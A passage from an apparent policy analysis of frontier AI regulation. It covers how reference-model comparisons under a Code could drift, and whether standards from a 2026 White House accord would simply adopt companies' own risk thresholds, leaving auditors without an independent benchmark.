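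This could lead to drift if each model became the reference for the next. Ten successive increases of 1 point would add up to 10 points, even if none of them looked important. The Code reduces this risk by requiring that the reference model either went through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The second option is closer to a reference interval than to a decision limit, since it starts from models that were already in use. But its cutoff date is fixed, so the comparison doesn't become looser as newer models appear.

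American standards could follow soon. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These standards may cover only how companies make and check their decisions, not which abilities are too dangerous. If they do include thresholds, copying them from the companies' current policies would be the quickest way to meet the deadline. That would make the companies' current thresholds the national minimum, including any they had recently loosened. Auditors could then confirm that a company had followed its policy, but they would have no independent standard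 for judging whether the policy was strict enough.
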